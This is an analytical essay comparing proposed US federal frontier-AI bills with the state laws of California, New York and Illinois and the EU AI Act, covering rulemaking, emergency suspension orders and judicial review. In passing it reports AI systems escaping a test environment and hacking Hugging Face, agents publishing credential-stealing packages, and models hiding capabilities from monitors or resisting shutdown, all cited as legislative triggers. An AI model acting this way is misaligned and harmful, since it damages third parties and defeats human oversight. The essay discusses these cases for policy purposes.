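In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered subjects as varied as frontier models, school lessons and data centre cooling. The draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards by rule, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Its table of contents lists whistleblower protections but no emergency power to suspend a model.

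Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It dropped the whistleblower section and added emergency orders. Its basic reporting duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies that have large revenues and AI budgets.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, all of them under section 553. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to finish three sets:

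- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks;
- a licensing system for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

That timetable is very tight. A 60-day comment period and two 90-day White House reviews, one of the proposal and one of the final rule, would take 240 days even if drafting took no time. The implementing office also does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the bill establishes it in a single line of the definitions.

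The Under Secretary might try to save time with an interim final rule, since a bill that adopts section 553 also adopts its good cause exception. Courts do not usually accept a statutory deadline as good cause on its own, but the D.C. Circuit did in *Methodist Hospital of Sacramento v. Shalala* (1994), where Congress had given officials less than five months to introduce a complicated new system for paying hospitals. Congress could avoid a dispute over good cause by expressly authorising interim final rules for the first round and setting a date by which the agency must answer comments.

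A late rule would do limited damage because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover and requires large developers to publish one within a year, whether or not the agency has finished the rule.

The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules every year, which suits a fast-changing field. The coverage thresholds are much less flexible. The Under Secretary would review them every two years and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to raise them, but the bill gives no power to lower them.

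The one-way threshold is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, which tell the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that capture the models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the bill's requirements. Even if a university researcher proved this in a comment, the agency would have no power to lower the threshold. The one-way threshold does protect small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but Congress would have to pass another law whenever the evidence supported a lower threshold.

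### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also give help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

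The word "imminent" may be a weaker requirement than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word almost meaningless. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide how to read it without deferring to Commerce.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing when serving the order. The order would also have to state its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it.

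A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see everything the Secretary relied on, and the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

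On paper, the bill gives developers an unusually strong right to see the evidence. *Ralls* entitled a company to see only the unclassified evidence, whereas this bill makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. The Secretary would apparently have to show that material to the developer or leave it out. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so nobody independent would judge the evidence at this stage.

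To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. It also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for judging such risks. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by never doing so. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a fresh finding based on current facts.

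The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models shows what these steps might have changed. The dates below assume that Commerce served a provisional order on June 12 and that Anthropic immediately asked for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

| Date | What the bill would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | An order stating its basis and the conditions for lifting it | Anthropic received an unpublished letter |
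| June 15 | A copy of the order and its basis sent to four congressional committees | No published explanation |
| June 26 | A written answer to Anthropic's request to lift the order | A second letter restored Mythos 5 for some users |
| June 30 | Nothing | Commerce withdrew the restriction |
| July 12 | A decision after the hearing | Both models were already back |
| July 27 | The latest date for the provisional order to expire | Both models were already back |

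Commerce would first have had to decide whether the jailbreak was a catastrophic risk. Anthropic argued in its defence that other public models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model such as GPT-5.5. Anthropic could still have argued that help available from a rival's product is "publicly available" assistance. Congress could easily fix the conflict between the two phrases.

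### When could a judge intervene?

Under the bill, courts generally could not review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. An 18-day restriction like the one in June would therefore begin and end before ordinary judicial review was possible. Even a 45-day shutdown might never reach a judge if the Secretary let the order lapse. The public might not see the reasons either, because Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that expired.

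An emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The Secretary could restrict a model for about three times as long without asking a judge.

The bill preserves claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could claim that officials had used a valid power to punish it for its speech, the kind of claim that succeeded before Judge Lin. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. A developer would probably rely on that case, but it might spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the court could hear its claim.

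After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days and then decide, under hard-look review, whether the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Apparently, the judge could not even pause the order without first finding it unlawful. Courts can usually suspend a decision when a challenge is likely to succeed, so this wording would remove one of the main protections against a mistaken order. A judge who took three months to study the evidence could finish after the first final order had expired.

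There are reasons to delay review. A judge asked to suspend an order on its second day would see a hurried file and might restore access to a dangerous model. The government would also have to reveal its evidence while still investigating. But Congress could address those problems by letting a judge hear an urgent application under seal after, say, a week, and suspend the order only if the Secretary could not show a reasonable basis for it. The judge would not have to settle every technical dispute.

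### One route for emergencies

The emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section. Any restriction that bypassed the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

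If the clause works, it would stop Commerce from using the export-control exemption to avoid giving evidence, as it did in June. It might also cover informal pressure like the pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model. However, only the developer gets the new right to sue. A developer that had agreed to a request would probably not sue, and a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not sue under the clause.

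The clause covers a restriction imposed wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk, so whether it applies depends heavily on the government's reason for acting. Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence services, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic concerned the reliability of a supplier. Officials could describe a future restriction in similar terms and argue that the clause did not apply. A court could look beyond the stated reason, as Judge Lin did, but the developer would first have to obtain evidence that it was false.

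The clause does not cover smaller models. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Commerce could not use the new emergency power, and the model's developer would not have the new protections. The government could still try export controls, so the developer could end up with fewer rights than the developer of a more powerful model.

A president might also claim constitutional power to respond to an attack, regardless of what Congress has enacted. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An exclusivity clause would make that will clear.

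### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would cover systems whose computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover a developer that used its best model only internally.

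The bills differ mainly in what triggers government action. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act on a risk. Under the other bill, Homeland Security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds don't require harm, and include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability or action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

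Some of these triggers are very easy to meet. Researchers often catch models concealing things in tests, so many developers might have a covered incident in their records of ordinary use. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, so a minor concealment should not lead to a full shutdown.

The triggers could also miss the events that inspired the bill. Lieu's office gives two examples in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion covers an attack that begins in a test and ends in another company's computers. The Fable jailbreak fits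 the triggers even less well, because a trusted partner demonstrated it and the worry was what people might do with the model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Findings | A preliminary basis, then written facts and reasons | A determination, reported to Congress |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
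| Court review | After a final order | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None stated |
| Rulemaking | Three sets of rules within 180 days | Definitions and shutdown rules within 90 days, then annually |
| Other federal powers | Excluded for imminent catastrophic risk | Unaffected |

The Kill Switch Act provides much less procedure inside the government. It does not require a hearing before or after an order, give the company a right to see the evidence, or specify when an order ends. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and silence for five days counts as a refusal. Aviation law uses the same two time limits when the FAA revokes a licence in an emergency, but the pilot petitions the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and can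 suspend the order if it finds no emergency.

However, a company could apparently go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The 60-day deadline applies to filing, not to the court's decision, so the judges could suspend an order within days if it looked unlawful. The bill sets no standard of review, so they would presumably apply the ordinary test of arbitrariness. They would have little to read, because the bill requires no written finding, but *Overton Park* and *Chenery* would stop the government from defending the order with reasons its lawyers thought of later. For an 18-day restriction, prompt court review would protect a company better than a hearing that came too late.

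Its rulemaking deadlines are even less realistic than those in the FRONTIER Act. Homeland Security would have 90 days to define who is covered and what a shutdown system must do, while considering small businesses and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A normal comment period could take two-thirds of that time. An engineer at a hospital or power company might know exactly what would fail if a model stopped working, but the department might not have time to find out.

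### Too slow or too powerful?

People who worry most about catastrophe could fairly say that the FRONTIER Act lets emergency orders lapse too easily. A provisional order lapses unless the Secretary completes a written finding by day 45. If a developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to complete the finding. Once the order lapses, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, or a final order, which requires a provisional order to be in force. The model could return to use because of a missed deadline, even if everyone at the hearing agreed that it was dangerous. A short extension approved by a judge would solve this without giving the Secretary open-ended power.

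The bill also does not require the Secretary to act. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could ignore the referral without explaining why. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a court would probably not intervene. Congress could at least require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing.

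Civil libertarians and developers have the opposite complaint. A Secretary could shut down a company's main product for 45 days on a preliminary view, without ever facing a judge. Disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Many developers train models this way, so one order could delay a whole line of research. The Kill Switch Act goes further, with no expiry date and fines of up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

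A safety group complained that the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly. The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes.

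Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add to it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new provisions on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face attack.

The politics were less favourable. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as its only action after introduction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 other AI measures, or versions of them, had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus and the president as still opposed to regulation. Both emergency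 bills will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

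## How are frontier AI rules made without hard-look review?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have written duties for developers directly into statutes, and the European Union has done the same in its AI Act. None of these lawmakers had to meet the requirements that bind American agencies, so their laws offer a rough comparison with what hard-look review would require.

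### What a legislature owes

A legislature may pick a threshold without compiling a file or answering objections, and courts then require very little evidence, much less than NHTSA had when it lost the airbag case. In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in plastic nonreturnable containers but allowed paperboard cartons. A state trial judge heard extensive evidence and found that the ban would not save energy or reduce waste, and that its real purpose was to help parts of the local dairy and pulpwood industries. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway because its benefits were "at least debatable." The Court went further in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case, writing that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data."

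The university researcher's comment on the hypothetical rule, about capable models just below 10²⁶ operations, would therefore probably not give a court grounds to strike down the same threshold in a statute. Legislators may address part of a problem without explaining why they left out the rest.

Laws that burden speech are the main exception. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech. The state AI laws also make companies publish statements, so a developer could ask a court for the same close scrutiny, which would require the state to have real evidence. The state could reply that a report on a company's own safety procedures is closer to an ordinary product disclosure, which courts treat more leniently.

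### What the three state laws fix

California's SB 53 closely resembles the hypothetical agency rule. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, which the former employee in the hypothetical docket wanted the agency to cover.

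New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's thresholds and most of its definitions. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first such requirement in any state.

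| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| What an agency may decide | Which federal reporting rules count as equivalent | Rules needed to carry out the Act | Which federal rules count as equivalent, plus forms and fees |
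| State procedure for a new rule | 45 days of comments, then review by a separate state office | 60 days of comments and a published assessment of them | 45 days of comments, then review by a committee of legislators |

The last row is of limited importance because these statutes leave little to rulemaking. California's procedure act is in some ways stricter than the federal one. An agency must respond to every objection to a proposed rule and show with substantial evidence that the rule is necessary, and the Office of Administrative Law can reject a rule that fails these requirements. But the only regulations that SB 53 expressly authorises the Office of Emergency Services to adopt are ones that let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's. The Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, considering stakeholders' views and scientific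 developments, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

Illinois's arrangement is even less formal. Its emergency management agency designates equivalent federal rules "on its website" and updates them through guidance. The Act's main sections give the agency no express power to write rules. A company could argue that a designation has the effect of a rule and should go through the state's comment procedure.

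New York delegated much more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have authority to make rules. A developer could challenge those rules in state court, which would ask whether they were arbitrary or lacked a rational basis. The office could therefore build a record close to the one a federal agency compiles, but only for the details the statute leaves open.

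### The evidence behind the statutes

California's legislators did have serious evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science," quoted in the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. He asked three academic and policy leaders for a report. Bommasani and colleagues circulated a draft in March 2025 and invited wider feedback through a form. The final report, dated June 2025, names 24 reviewers, most of them from universities and research institutes, and none listed an AI developer as an employer. It also has a chapter on the criticisms and the resulting changes.

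That process looks much like notice and comment, and it influenced the law. The bill that became SB 53 at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports in July, after the report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting harm. The statute's findings cite the report and testimony from legislative hearings.

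A court would still have very little to test. The report sets out principles and takes no position on any bill, so it does not defend the text that California enacted. The people who wrote it chose which criticisms to answer, and legislators could ignore the whole document. SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold had already appeared in SB 1047 and President Biden's order. Several people who wrote the report had signed the 2024 statement that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds then in use. If an agency had relied on the report to justify 10²⁶, a commenter would have quoted that statement and the agency would have had to respond. The legislature did not explain the number in SB 53's findings. It did concede there that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed," but it left this weakness, the threshold's main one, unresolved.

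The public also had little time to examine the final wording. The California Legislature's official bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates the last amendments to September 5, 2025, and the Assembly passed the bill a week later. The analysis lists three advocacy groups as sponsors, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. A legislature can depend on advocates for its information just as an agency can depend on industry, which sometimes wrote the first drafts of EPA's air toxics rules.

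New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's work. New York's legislature had passed its own version in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and 98 days later she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The governor and legislative leaders settled the changes between themselves, and few agencies could revise a major rule that fast.

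Illinois moved even faster. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that a floor amendment replaced the entire text of SB 315 before the Senate passed it on May 21, 2026. The legislature finished with the bill eight days later. A legislature that copies an existing law saves time and spares companies from conflicting duties, but it also copies any mistakes in that law.

California has since begun to strengthen its law. On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies and attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Newsom gave a state agency 59 days to consult national experts and recommend amendments, and the order did not require a public comment period. In November the agency called for safety standards set by the state, emergency shutdown powers and authority to limit AI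 systems that design their own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had also reviewed the 2025 draft.

These proposals need better evidence than SB 53 did. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A mistaken reporting duty wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken shutdown could disrupt thousands of businesses. But if the legislature enacts both measures, courts will probably review the economic judgements behind them equally leniently.

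### How Europe set its rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and published an impact assessment with it. Neither document contained the rules later added for general-purpose models, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. The European Parliament added duties for such models to its version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a compromise in closed negotiations in December.

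Under the compromise, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that pose systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble says that training computation is one approximation of a model's capabilities and that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. It does not compare the 10²⁵ threshold with 10²⁴ or 10²⁶.

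The Act provides several ways to correct a poor threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could only raise the threshold.

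Much of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts chaired the working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had also reviewed California's draft report. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version. Participation was unequal because developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts missed their May 2025 deadline and finished on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began.

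The Commission published guidelines on the model rules eight days later. Neither document binds companies or courts, but developers have good reason to follow both. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, has said it will enforce them according to its own reading, and promises companies that sign the code "increased trust." OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. As with American guidance, a company may find it hard to challenge such documents in court. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice refused to hear even a member state's challenge to a non-binding recommendation on online gambling.

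### What European judges check

EU treaties require every legal act, including legislation, to state its reasons. The reasons for a general law can be short, and the EU has no general duty to answer each significant comment. When lawmakers make complex technical or economic choices, judges normally ask only whether the lawmakers committed a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded them.

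Judges sometimes apply that test more carefully than its wording suggests. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court of Justice examined a reform of cotton subsidies. The member states' ministers had relied on a study of cotton's future profitability that left out some labour costs, and they had not examined the likely effect on cotton-processing factories. The Court held that lawmakers must be able to show that they considered the relevant facts, and annulled the reform. It left the rules in place until the ministers replaced them, much like an American remand without vacatur. A US court would almost certainly not strike down an ordinary economic statute because lawmakers had overlooked labour costs.

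*Afton Chemical* (2010) is closer to the AI Act's history because the disputed rules, EU limits on the fuel additive MMT, had not appeared in the Commission's original proposal or its impact assessment. The Court of Justice upheld the limits because lawmakers were free to depart from the assessment and had considered scientific evidence from elsewhere. The Commission could defend the 10²⁵ threshold the same way, but it would have to produce some evidence that lawmakers already had when they chose the number.

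Like the court in *Ethyl*, European judges accept action under uncertainty. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. Lawmakers did not have to wait for proof of harm, but they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and they needed scientific reasons for departing from the committee's advice.

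A developer might struggle to bring such a case. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which the Court rejected a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could import clementines, companies have rarely been able to challenge general EU legislation directly. A developer would usually have to wait until the Commission designated its model or fined it, then argue that the underlying rule was invalid. It could also make that argument in a national court, as Afton did. Researchers who thought the threshold was too high would have even less chance of a hearing.

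### One incident under two laws

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested both California's definitions and Europe's. Nobody died or suffered a physical injury.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require serious harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk," which a developer may find hard to judge. The law might not cover the main model involved, because no public information confirms whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fix any of these problems by regulation.

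Europe's statute has a similar flaw. Its definition of a serious incident covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. Lawmakers wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical objects, so the definition probably excludes the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission had said in its 2025 guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count too, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

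The guidelines probably helped, but they do not fully fix the problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. If OpenAI disputes the Commission's reading, a court will have to decide whether the Act supports that reading.

The institute wants California to expand the definition and let the Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation. This would give the state some of Europe's flexibility, while companies and researchers would have the right to comment on each new category and get a response from the agency. Legislators could act soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as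 Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Comparing the systems

| | US federal agency rule | State statutes | EU rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a binding duty | About four years on average in GAO's sample of 16 rules | 12 to 23 months from the first bill | 51 months from the first proposal, 26 from Parliament's version |
| Published reasons | Detailed, with answers to significant comments | Brief findings or none | A preamble, with more detail in the guidelines |
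| Participation | Anyone may comment | Lobbying and hearings, with invited experts in California | Consultations and open drafting of the code |
| Correcting a mistake | Usually another rulemaking | Usually another statute | Delegated act for the threshold, guidelines for some gaps |
| Test in court | Hard-look review | Any conceivable rational basis, stricter for speech | Manifest error |

The states were faster, but their lead is smaller than it looks in the table. GAO's average includes work that agencies did before proposing a rule, while the state figures start when a legislator introduced a bill. California took 12 months counting from SB 53, or about 23 counting from SB 1047, its failed predecessor. But the longer state figures include time that legislators gave companies to prepare. Illinois enacted its law five months after the first bill for an act of that name appeared in February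 2026, then postponed the main duties until 2028.

The EU AI Act took about as long to pass as a major American rule takes to make, even without hard-look review. Getting 27 governments and an elected parliament to agree can take as long as litigation. But once the Act was in place, the Commission could interpret it within months, whereas California's officials have to ask legislators to change a definition.

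None of these laws has been litigated much. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. The duties in Europe started in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers under the Act until a year later. Few developers have had a strong reason to sue, either. California's legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires what they were already doing.

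### What three years of experience can show

In the three years since European negotiators reached their compromise, governments have imposed testing and reporting duties without an American-style evidentiary record. Some of these laws had serious drafting gaps, which the first major incident exposed in both California and Europe. A comment period might have caught these gaps, though agencies overlook things too.

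Three years is too short to tell whether the laws prevent catastrophes, and a period that short without a disaster would be almost no evidence either way. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 without a law and 1 in 200 with one. The chance of no disaster in three years is then about 97% without the law and 98.5% with it.

A fair test of hard-look review would also need a similar federal rule that had gone through it, and no such rule exists. The governments that did act differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of review. The EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people and has one enforcer for these rules, while each state shares its authority with the federal government and might lose it if Congress displaces state law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing a milder one, so the surviving laws are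 partly those companies were willing to accept. Legislators in the three states also copied from each other, so their laws are not independent cases.

New York may eventually provide a better comparison. Its new office could write detailed rules, subject to public comment and court review, for duties nearly the same as those California put directly into its statute. Researchers could then see which state published better reasons and corrected its mistakes sooner. They would find it much harder to tell which process made models safer, because a developer will probably publish one framework that satisfies every state.
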